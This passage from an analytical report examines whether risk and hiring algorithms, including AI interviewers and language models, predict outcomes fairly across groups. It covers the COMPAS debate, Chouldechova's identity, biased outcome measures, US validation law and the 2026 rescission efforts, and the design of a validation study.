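ProPublica based its case mainly on the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to have had a medium or high score as White defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe replied with the last row. Among defendants with a medium or high score, Black and White defendants reoffended at about the same rate, with a slightly higher rate for Black defendants.

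Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, objected that ProPublica had ignored the accepted standards for test bias, and applied the Cleary test to ProPublica's data. Among 5,278 Black and White defendants, the risk scores' AUC for telling reoffenders from non-reoffenders was .70 for Black defendants and .69 for White defendants. The slopes were almost equal. At the same score, Black defendants' odds of a new arrest were 9% higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a sample of 3,967, they found no evidence of bias for violent arrest either.

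The reanalysis answers the charge that COMPAS overstated Black defendants' risk of arrest, but saying there is "no evidence" of any difference is too strong. At the same score, Black defendants' odds of violent arrest were 24% higher than White defendants'. Adding race to the model of violent arrest improved its chi-square by 5.15, which corresponds to a p-value of about .02. That doesn't meet the .001 threshold Flores and colleagues had recommended, but they recommended it for samples of more than 10,000, and this sample was much smaller. Their models also adjust for age and sex, while a judge may see only the score. Without those adjustments, 35% of low-risk Black defendants were arrested again, compared with 29% of low-risk White defendants. All these differences are in the same direction as those for the PCRA.

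Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. That is a fair point about validity for a particular use, but it is at least as much a criticism of Broward County, which used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions. They also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. Counting only scores of 8 and above as high risk lowers the false positive rates to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants, but it raises the ratio between the two rates from about two to nearly three.

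The data also have a flaw. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica applied the two-year limit correctly to people who did not reoffend but kept too many who did. This inflates the base rates and positive predictive values but doesn't affect the false positive and false negative rates, because each of those covers only people with the same outcome.

### Why both sides could be right

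The two sides calculated different conditional probabilities. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) writes them out side by side. ProPublica calculated the probability of a given COMPAS score among people who did or did not reoffend, while Northpointe calculated the probability of reoffending among people with a given score. When groups have different base rates of reoffending, the two calculations generally lead to different conclusions about fairness.

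Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved this with an identity. Let p be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting people. Out of N people, pN reoffend, and the instrument labels pN(1 − FNR) of them high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones, so there are pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

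Suppose an instrument has a PPV of .60 and an FNR of .35 in both of two groups, each with 1,000 people:

| | Base rate .5 | Base rate .4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffend, labelled high risk | 325 | 260 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| Don't reoffend, labelled high risk | 217 | 173 |
| False positive rate | .43 | .29 |

A high-risk label is right 60% of the time in both groups, and the instrument misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but people who don't reoffend are much more likely to get the label in the first group. Unless prediction is perfect, no redesign can remove this conflict while the base rates differ; it can only shift the inequality to another measure. Chouldechova calculated that lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to match White defendants', with equal predictive values, would raise Black defendants' false negative rate to about .7, so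 COMPAS would miss most of those who reoffend. She thinks it may be preferable in some cases for an agency to use different cut-offs for the two groups and accept that a high-risk label means something different for each.

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness at all. A small change to the table supports that view. Suppose police in the first group's neighbourhood start arresting people on trivial grounds, which adds 250 people to the table who all get low scores and never reoffend. The group's false positive rate falls from 217 in 500 to 217 in 750, or .29. It now equals the second group's rate, although nobody's treatment has improved and 250 people have been arrested needlessly.

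Error rates do measure which group is harmed more by the mistakes. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the average difference in punishment between non-reoffenders in the two groups equals the penalty times the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's rates and a penalty of 12 months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about 2.6 months more on average than White defendants who would not have reoffended. This disparity is a serious objection to using the score for punishment, even if the score predicts arrest equally well for both groups. The objection is much weaker when a high score leads to help finding a job.

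So a score can have unequal error rates without being a biased predictor, and a particular use of it can be unjust even if it predicts equally well for each group. In hiring, likewise, if a score predicts performance equally well for two groups but a smaller share of applicants in one group would do well, good applicants from that group will generally be rejected more often than good applicants from the other.

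### When the criterion is biased

The Cleary test assumes that the outcome is measured accurately, but these studies measured arrests or criminal charges, and many crimes lead to neither. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often, the test can miss a real bias.

Suppose that, among people with a score of 7, 40% of group A and 60% of group B commit another crime. Police watch group A more closely and arrest 60% of its reoffenders, compared with 40% of group B's. The arrest rate is 24% in both groups, so the score passes the test even though it overstates group A's risk of crime relative to group B's.

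Skeem and Lowenkamp knew of this problem and relied mainly on violent arrests, because police have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for robbery than for drug possession. They also cite surveys in which victims' descriptions of their attackers match the racial make-up of arrests, and studies of self-reported offending, which reasonably support using violent arrest. But only 7% of their sample had a violent arrest, while 27% had any arrest, so the more trustworthy criterion covers a small part of the behaviour the PCRA is supposed to predict.

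They are less convincing when they reject the idea of "bias predicting bias", in which biased arrest records predict biased future arrests. One of their reasons is that criminal history predicts violent arrest about equally well in both groups. But one might also see this if the same policing shaped both the records and the later arrests.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) goes further and disputes the base rates. It finds no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. If the true rates were equal, Chouldechova's identity would no longer force a choice between equal predictive values and equal error rates. A score that fits arrests equally well in both groups would then misstate the risk of crime. The claim conflicts with the victim surveys that Skeem and Lowenkamp cite for robbery, though it is more plausible for offences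 that police find by searching for them. The relevant rates are those among defendants and people under supervision, which may differ from those in the wider population.

Other outcome records have similar problems. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of the RisCanvi system that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, points out that a return to prison doesn't always mean a new crime. It also examines how many equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions, which better records would not solve. An individual's result may therefore look arbitrary even when the average for the group is fair.

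Nobody has a list of undetected crimes to check these scores against. Researchers in health care had a better measure of what they wanted to know. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helps US hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as more time with nurses. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year on the assumption that expensive patients are the ones who need help.

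The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm looked fair when they used cost as the criterion. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the algorithm failed badly when they used illness as the criterion, because at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

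Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including difficulty getting care, less trust in doctors, and discrimination. They then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the enrolment score with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

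Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the hospital's data. When a model predicted chronic conditions instead of costs, the share of Black patients in its highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. The model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

An employer can make the same mistake with supervisors' ratings. If supervisors and an AI interviewer both mark down agents with a foreign accent, the AI's scores may predict the ratings equally well for every group. Comparing the scores with the share of bills each agent resolves could expose the problem, if customers don't also hang up on agents because of their accent.

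### Gaps that appear without a biased score

The test can also find a difference when the score works in the same way for everyone. One cause is unreliability. Suppose group A's true scores average 60 and group B's average 50, and the test has a reliability of .70 in both. Someone with an observed score of 55 has probably had some bad luck if they belong to group A and some good luck if they belong to group B. The best estimates of their true scores are 60 + .70 × (55 − 60) = 56.5 and 50 + .70 × (55 − 50) = 53.5. If performance depends only on the true score, the person from group A will do better on average, and the regression will show an intercept gap of

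slope on the true score × (1 − reliability) × difference between the group averages

This makes a common line overpredict for the lower-scoring group. The PCRA results fit this pattern, since White offenders had lower average scores and the common line overpredicted for them. In the matched sample, the average scores differed by 1.14 points and the internal consistency was .71. If .71 is the right reliability, measurement error alone would make White offenders' odds of arrest about 11% lower than those of Black offenders with the same score. The observed odds were 8% lower for any arrest and 17% lower for violent arrest. Internal consistency probably understates the reliability of a checklist with such different items, so the effect of error may be smaller, but it could still account for a good part of the difference in odds.

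An intercept gap can also arise because the score leaves out a variable. Skeem and Lowenkamp tested each part of the PCRA separately. With the drug and alcohol items alone, White people's odds of any arrest were 31% lower than those of Black people with the same score. With the total score, they were only 8% lower. The two groups had similar drug and alcohol scores but different criminal histories, so leaving out criminal history produced most of the apparent bias. An employer should therefore test all the information it uses to decide. An intercept gap for an interview score might disappear once the regression includes a work sample. If the employer hires on the interview alone, however, the gap still affects its applicants.

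Small samples cause the opposite problem by hiding large differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between standardized slopes of .30 and .20, a study needs about 1,500 people in each group. HireVue's five studies of job performance had 1,124 people altogether. If 17% of them were Black, as in the company's main sample, the pooled data would have an 80% chance of detecting a slope difference only if it was about .22 or more. The average correlation was .24, so the test could easily miss a score that predicted performance for most applicants but hardly at all for Black applicants. A result of "no significant difference" from a study of this size is therefore weak evidence that the slopes are equal. A confidence interval would show how large a difference remains plausible.

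### Language models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full test on a general-purpose language model's judgements of people, using their later behaviour as the criterion. A few recent studies come close in some respects.

The nearest study is *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias in Essay Scoring?* (2025), which used regression to test whether a model's scoring errors varied with students' gender and first language. Errors differed significantly by gender in only one set of essays and by first language in five. In four sets, the effect of first language also depended on whether the model correctly guessed that language from the essay. But the study measured error as the difference from a human grader's score, so the regression can't detect a bias that the model shares with the graders. Later grades in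 a writing course would be a better criterion.

*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) used the COMPAS data, which include outcomes. A language model labelled defendants as high or low risk, and a second model rated the fairness of each step in its reasoning. In one case, two chains of reasoning led to a high-risk label, but only one relied on race. Removing such reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't ensure that a label predicts the same outcome for both groups, as the health algorithm, which did not use race, shows.

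In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), 18 models rated fictional applicants in all 32 combinations of sex, race, age, citizenship and education, ten times each. This design isolates the effect of each attribute on the ratings, as name-swap audits do for names. But fictional applicants have no job performance to compare with their ratings, so there is no way to test whether a rating of 7 predicts the same performance for a man without a degree as for a woman with one.

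Researchers could begin to fill the gap with existing records by having a language model give each Broward County defendant a numerical risk score, using only information available at the time, and then fitting the regression to the known outcomes. They would have to correct the error that Barenstein found and check that the model had not memorized the public data in training. The result would not apply to hiring, and arrests would still be a flawed criterion, but the records cover thousands of people in each group, which is enough to detect a moderate difference in slopes.

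## The Uniform Guidelines and New York City's bias audit law

US law does not generally require a private employer's hiring tool to predict job performance. The electricity company could use an AI to interview every applicant for its billing jobs without ever comparing the scores with agents' work. Federal law calls for evidence of validity only when a tool selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another, and in 2026 the federal government began withdrawing the rules on what that evidence should contain. New York City has a law specifically for automated hiring tools, but employers can comply without any evidence of validity.

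### Griggs and the 1978 Guidelines

The federal rules grew out of a lawsuit against Duke Power, which required applicants to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court was interpreting Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers use the term disparate impact for liability based on a requirement's unequal effects rather than the employer's intent.

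Seven years later, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies turned the ruling into a procedure. Under their *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, an employer first compares the selection rates of racial, ethnic and sex groups. If the rates show no adverse impact, the agencies encourage validation but don't require it. If they do, the agencies treat the tool as discriminatory unless the employer validates it with content, criterion-related or construct evidence. The employer should also look for alternatives and, among tools of about equal validity, use the one with the least adverse impact.

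Under the Guidelines, evidence that is good enough to justify a pass mark on an AI tool's scores may not justify ranking applicants by those scores, if ranking has more adverse impact. The Guidelines also do not accept a tool's name, its advertising or its seller's testimonials as evidence of validity, so labelling a score "conscientiousness" would not help to validate it.

The agencies look first at the whole hiring process. If an AI screen rejects more women than men but the final hires are balanced, they will not usually ask the employer to validate the screen. This enforcement policy doesn't protect the employer in court. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result is no defence against claims by people rejected at an earlier, discriminatory step.

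### The four-fifths rule

The agencies use a rule of thumb, still in the federal code (EEOC, 2024), to decide whether a difference counts as adverse impact. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and generally treat a result below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact. If the electricity company selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio is .20/.30, or .67, which is below four fifths, so the company should validate its tool.

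The ratio does not account for sample size. With 100 men and 100 women, selection rates of 30% and 20% give a ratio of .67, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the tool treated both groups alike. With 10,000 of each, rates of 30% and 28% give a ratio of .93, well above the four-fifths threshold, although chance would produce a gap that large only about twice in a thousand times.

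The section containing the rule allows the agencies to act on smaller differences that are statistically and practically significant, and to disregard larger ones that rest on small numbers, but it doesn't specify a test or a significance level. *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, a critical article with almost the same title as the Guidelines, calls the rule arbitrary. It also objects that the section doesn't discuss significance testing, which overstates the problem.

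The ratio also depends on the cut-off. In the HireVue research, Black applicants for the maintenance job scored .20 standard deviations below White applicants on average. If scores follow a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, that one difference gives all of these results:

| White applicants above the cut-off | Black applicants above the cut-off | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | .92 |
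| 50% | 42% | .84 |
| 25% | 19% | .76 |
| 5% | 3.3% | .65 |

The tool would pass the four-fifths rule at an employer that rejects only the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants, but fail at one that interviews only the highest-scoring twentieth. A vendor therefore can't promise that its tool has no adverse impact without knowing how the employer will use it.

### What New York City asks for

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement. An employer that uses such a tool must have had an independent auditor examine it within the previous year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an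 employer may publish a ratio of .40 and keep using the tool, though the published ratio would be useful evidence for potential plaintiffs.

For tools that produce scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the HireVue example, the ratio of these shares is about .84 or .85, depending on group sizes. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could publish that figure even if the ratio of the groups' selection rates was .65.

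Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study led by Lucas Wright, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The study doesn't count the rest as violations, because some employers may not use automated tools and others may have decided that their tools don't "substantially assist" decision-making. Employers largely decide this for themselves. Those with poor impact ratios have the most reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to them, so the published ratios are probably better than typical ones.

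The city hasn't done much to check compliance with the law. The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the law's enforcement found that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the right agency.

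Better enforcement would produce more impact ratios but no evidence that the tools can distinguish good applicants from bad ones.

### A lottery can pass

Suppose the electricity company has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and 500 openings. It could choose people at random or by their scores on a simulation of billing calls, which correlate .40 with later performance.

| | Lottery | Call simulation |
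|---|---|---|
| Hired from group A | 250 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Hired from group B | 250 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | .67 |
| Correlation with performance | 0 | .40 |
| Average performance of hires, in standard deviations above the applicant average | 0 | About .5 |
| Local Law 144, if software does the selecting | Publish the ratio | Publish the ratio |
| Uniform Guidelines | No validation required | Validation and a search for alternatives |

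The lottery has a perfect impact ratio and is useless for choosing agents. A candidate who compared the two published audits would reasonably think the lottery was the better tool. The Guidelines wouldn't rule out the lottery either, because they don't require evidence of validity for a tool without adverse impact. But they do let the company defend the simulation by showing that it predicts performance and that no equally valid alternative has less adverse impact.

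A very noisy score comes close to being a lottery. Adding random error to a score shrinks the standardized gap between groups and the correlation with performance by the same factor, the square root of the share of variance that isn't noise. If a score has a group gap of .50 standard deviations and a validity of .40, an employer that selects 25% of the higher-scoring group selects 12% of the other, for a ratio of .48. If added noise then makes up nine tenths of the variance, and the employer moves the cut-off to keep selecting 25% of the higher-scoring group, the gap falls to .16 and the validity to .13, while the ratio rises to .81, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.

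The personality tools that gave the same person different scores for a résumé and a LinkedIn profile might do well in a bias audit for this reason. A good impact ratio is useful only if the employer also knows how valid the tool is.

With few applicants, even a fair lottery often fails the four-fifths rule. If it picks 20 people from two groups of 40, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher will fall below .80 about 44% of the time.

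### The government's case against the Guidelines

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Guidelines unlawful and unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion answering a question from the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. Such opinions guide federal agencies but don't bind the courts.

The opinion's central argument is that an employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results may start choosing people by race to make the results equal, and that the Constitution doesn't allow the government to push employers into doing that. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was illegal discrimination.

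The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a means of detecting probable intentional discrimination, with three limits:

1. Employers need to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and selection procedures are presumed to be related to the job.
2. The person suing must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity.
3. That person must also prove that an alternative with less impact would work equally well, taking account of cost.

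The first limit weakens validation the most, because it replaces evidence with a presumption. The opinion presumes that certain practices are job-related, including aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, which are very close to the two requirements that Duke Power lost over in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel reads *Griggs* as a case with a serious risk of intentional discrimination, and points out that Duke Power introduced its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair reason to suspect the company, but it doesn't justify presuming that another employer's test works. The Court in *Griggs* relied on the lack of any significant relationship between the requirements and job performance.

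The opinion also objects to how burdensome validation is, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. This is a serious complaint for a small employer, but the opinion's examples are poorly chosen. They include a full description of the criterion, the averages and standard deviations of the scores, and any statistical corrections. A reader needs all of these to interpret a validity coefficient, as the missing standard deviations in the HireVue research showed.

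Another objection is that nearly every practice has some adverse impact on some group, so the Guidelines make employers think about race all the time. The four-fifths rule reduces this problem by excluding most small gaps, but an employer still has to collect data to find out whether its gap is small. It is hard to see how anyone could detect adverse impact without that data.

### Where the rescission stands

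The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel office, acted first. It issued an interim rule that removes references to the Guidelines from its regulations, and invited comments for 60 days. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the rule took effect on 31 July and makes little practical difference to private employers. It also makes less difference to federal agencies than the announcement implies, because OPM still requires hiring methods to be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound job analysis.

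*The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) describes two plans. As of July, the agency planned to rescind the guidance on validation in November 2026, effective January 2027, without asking for public comment. A separate proposal, which must go through public comment, would end the duty to keep records of selection by race, sex and ethnicity. By October the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (Law360). No final rule appears to have been published by early December.

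The record-keeping proposal may matter more than it seems. The agencies may now infer adverse impact if an employer has kept no data and employs fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest. Without the duty to keep records, an employer could avoid finding out its ratio, and an applicant would find it very hard to prove that a tool had caused a disparity.

If the EEOC rescinded its copy of the Guidelines, the Labor Department's copy would remain. That copy was still in force in mid-June, according to *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The EEOC notes that its plan would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

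### What still binds employers

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an agency can't repeal a statute. Once a plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, the employer must still demonstrate that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Private plaintiffs can sue whatever the EEOC does. The National Law Review points out that rescinding the Guidelines would remove the accepted method of proving this defence, but employers would still have to prove it. Courts may keep using the Guidelines' principles, or they may adopt the Justice Department's much weaker test. An employer that destroys its validation records now is relying on courts to adopt the weaker test. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders consider the Justice Department's opinion a risk to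 employers.

State law adds to the uncertainty. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. An employer that recruits nationally will probably have to follow the strictest state's rules.

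The best-known lawsuit over AI hiring tools, *Mobley v. Workday*, has produced little about validity so far. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its screening tools rejected him more than 100 times. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed him to proceed by arguing that Workday acts as the employers' agent. In May 2025, it gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Neither ruling tested any validity evidence, because they concerned only whom Mobley could sue and who could join him. A trial of the age claim might not test it either. Neither the Guidelines nor the Justice Department's opinion covers age discrimination, and federal age law lets a defendant rely on a "reasonable factor other than age", which is easier to show than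 business necessity.

### Psychologists' quarrel with the Guidelines

SIOP strongly opposes rescission. In a December 2025 brief, it argues that without the Guidelines, managers will treat "merit" as whatever they personally like, and employers will face different standards in different courts and states. If the government rescinds the Guidelines, SIOP wants a modernized replacement that keeps job analysis, validation and documentation.

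The economic part of the brief is weaker. SIOP claims that well-designed selection can raise productivity by 20–50% and cites the 2022 paper by Sackett and colleagues, which lowered the estimates of validity. Hiring the top tenth of applicants by structured interview raises average performance by about .74 standard deviations. That would be a 50% gain only if the standard deviation of workers' output were about two thirds of the average and the alternative were hiring at random.

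Many psychologists wanted to change the Guidelines long before 2026. In *The Uniform Guidelines Are a Detriment to the Field of Personnel Selection* (2011), McDaniel, Kepes and Banks argued that the rules had become substantially inconsistent with the science. They had three main complaints. The Guidelines treat the kinds of validity as separate, though the field has since unified them. The Guidelines also favor a new study at each workplace, though pooled research can show that some tests predict performance in many jobs. Finally, they treat adverse impact as a warning that a test is flawed, though a sound test may also produce it by measuring a real difference between applicants.

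The same journal published several replies, including James Outtz's *Abolishing the Uniform Guidelines: Be Careful What You Wish For*. The Guidelines themselves also offer part of an answer, because they say the agencies will consider new validation methods as psychologists come to accept them. But they are also tied to professional standards from 1974, and after five decades a promise to consider new methods isn't a substitute for a revision.

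McDaniel and colleagues are right in their third complaint that unequal selection rates don't show that a test is biased. But adverse impact is useful for deciding when to investigate a test, because an employer can calculate it from hiring records within weeks, whereas the regression test for differential prediction needs performance data for hundreds of people in each group.

The complaint about local studies is weaker now, at least for AI. Pooled research can replace a local study only if there is research to pool. Cognitive tests have been studied for a century, but HireVue has only five published studies, and most language-model screeners have none. Validity also varies widely between settings, even for structured interviews. For a new AI tool, the older demand for evidence from the job in question seems about right.

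### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Some legal scholars think validity is the wrong focus when a computer has built the model. Barocas and Selbst warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that an employer whose model was trained to find correlations will nearly always have one to show a court, so the business-necessity defence could become almost automatic. Black, Koepke and colleagues noted in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that developers can usually build many models that predict about equally well but affect groups differently. They argued that the law should therefore expect companies to make a reasonable search for one with less adverse impact before using any of them.

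Machine learning lets a developer train 1,000 versions of a scoring model over a weekend to see which has the smallest group gap, which would be impossible with a paper test. HireVue's psychologists already do something similar when they choose how heavily to penalize group differences.

But the search can't replace validation, because two models can't be called equally good until someone has chosen a criterion and measured it. If the criterion is recruiters' past choices, the search will find a model that imitates recruiters but discriminates less. If there is no criterion, the least discriminatory model is one that picks applicants at random. The Guidelines avoid this mistake by limiting the comparison of impact to tools that are about equally valid.

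The search can also mislead developers, because some models will look fairer in testing by chance. Suppose 100 models all select 30% of one group and 25% of another in the long run, and a developer tests them on 200 applicants from each group. If the models' chance errors were independent, the model with the best result for the second group would appear to favour that group by about 6 points. The 5-point gap against the group would return once the employer began using the model. Real models share applicants and training data, which makes the effect smaller, but the developer should still check the chosen model on new applicants.

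The government's new position also creates a legal obstacle. The Office of Legal Counsel treats even a race-neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. The office doesn't discuss how developers train models, but a company that chose a model because it selected more Black applicants than another would have reason to worry. A penalty like HireVue's might raise the same question. A developer could answer that it was removing a measurement error, such as credit for vocabulary the job doesn't need, but it would need evidence of what the score measures and predicts.

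## A validation study for an AI that judges people

The electricity company could comply with New York City's law by publishing a table of impact ratios and still not know whether its software picks good billing staff. Suppose a vendor offers it an AI agent that reads applications, interviews every candidate by voice and ranks them for the job. To find out whether the ranking is any good, the company would need a study lasting about eighteen months, six to hire enough people and twelve to see how they work. SIOP's 2023 principles for AI-based assessments describe what such a study should establish.

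### The claim and the job

The company first writes down a testable claim that it hopes to support. For example, it might claim that among people who apply for the billing job, those the AI ranks higher will get better ratings from supervisors and settle more bills in one call. The claim that the AI "identifies talent" is too vague to test. The claim should also include how the company will use the ranking, because a ranking that separates weak applicants from average ones could justify rejecting the bottom fifth but not help in choosing the top tenth.

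*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to ask whether a claim concerns something directly observable or an abstract quality, and whether they have measured that thing or something else. The further the claim goes beyond the measurement, the more evidence it needs. The share of bills settled in one call is observable, so a correlation with it is direct evidence. If the vendor also reports a "patience" score, that label needs convergent and discriminant evidence as well. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* explains the same approach to policymakers.

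The job analysis then determines what the AI should look for. Tippins says an assessment should cover the important abilities that people need on their first day. If the company teaches its billing software to all new staff, the AI shouldn't give credit for knowing it. The psychologist can also note possible sources of evidence for each ability. An interview can show how well someone explains a bill, but a short typing exercise is a better test of whether they record the outcome accurately.

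### Freezing the system

A validation report should describe the AI system more precisely than "We tested ChatGPT." *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends recording the exact model version, access method, dates, instructions, sampling and reasoning settings, tools, and number of runs. The vendor should agree to keep that configuration available and unchanged until every applicant in the study has been interviewed.

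If the AI has a web search tool, its assessment of an applicant may change when somebody else with the same name gets into the news. The company should switch off any tool that the job analysis doesn't justify.

The company should also save the result of each stage, because it couldn't tell from the final ranking alone which stage to fix. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes a model of how measurement problems compound in automated systems with several stages. Suppose the AI reads an application correctly 95% of the time, asks about the right gaps 90% of the time and scores the answers properly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three stages go right for only 77% of applicants.

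### Consistency before prediction

The company can check in a few weeks whether the AI's scores are consistent. It pays 100 recent applicants to do the interview twice, a week apart, and has the AI score each transcript twice. Suppose the two scores for the same transcript correlate .95, but the scores from the two interviews correlate only .65. Most of the error then comes from differences between the conversations, such as which follow-up questions the AI asked or which past job the applicant remembered. Scoring each transcript ten times would hardly help, but averaging the scores from two interviews would raise the reliability from .65 to .79.

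With 100 people, a correlation of .65 has a 95% confidence interval from about .52 to .75. That is precise enough to identify a very poor system before the company spends a year on it.

### Scores that nobody uses

The AI then interviews and ranks everyone who applies, and the company hides the rankings from the recruiters. The recruiters read the transcripts, write down their own ratings and decide whom to hire. Applicants might make less effort if they knew the interviews didn't count, so it matters that the recruiters rely on them. The recruiters and the AI also judge the same material. Supervisors mustn't see the rankings either, since they might be generous to someone the AI ranked highly.

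Suppose the company hires 400 people, of whom 340 are still there after six months and 280 after twelve. At both points, two supervisors rate each remaining person, and the company counts how many of that person's customers had to call again. The twelve-month ratings leave out 120 people, many of whom may have left because they were bad at the job or hated it. The company would be sensible to decide in advance that the six-month ratings are the main result. Staying for a year can be a separate outcome, which the company knows for all 400.

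The study still provides little evidence about the applicants whom recruiters reject, unless the company hires some of them by lottery or uses another remedy for missing outcomes.

### How many people

Tippins advises researchers to set the sample size before they start. For a correlation r, the usual calculation first converts r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

because the sampling error of z is close to normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). The number of people needed is then

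n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84)/z)²

The 1.96 is the threshold for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing it. If the true correlation is .24, as in the HireVue studies, z is .245 and n is about 134. Here n is the number of people with performance data, not the number of applicants.

Having a second supervisor rate each person reduces the number of people the study needs. If one supervisor's rating has a reliability of .61, the average of two has a reliability of .76. The expected correlation then rises from .24 to about .27, so the company needs about 107 people.

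But 134 people are only enough to show that the ranking is better than chance. If the correlation in that sample were exactly .24, the 95% confidence interval would run from .07 to .39, so the tool could be nearly useless or very good. Estimating the correlation to within about .05 would take roughly 1,370 people. With the company's 340, the interval would run from about .14 to .34.

### Prediction by group

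The regression test for differential prediction needs far more people, because it compares two uncertain estimates. Telling a correlation of .30 in one group from .15 in another requires

n = 3 + 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84)/(z₁ − z₂))²

in each group. Here z₁ is .310 and z₂ is .151, so n is about 630. (Comparing regression slopes instead gives about 660.) If the smaller group makes up only a fifth of the staff, the total rises from about 1,260 to about 1,960.

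With 340 people, 68 of them in the smaller group, the company could estimate the difference between the two correlations only to within about ±.27, and it should report that interval. A constant gap, where one group performs .20 standard deviations better than the other at every score, is easier to detect but still requires about 370 people in each group.

Few employers could do this alone, but the vendor could do it by combining results from several call centres that use the same frozen version and collect the same performance measures. Customers therefore have good reason to agree on those measures before they buy.

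### Recruiters and a simple formula

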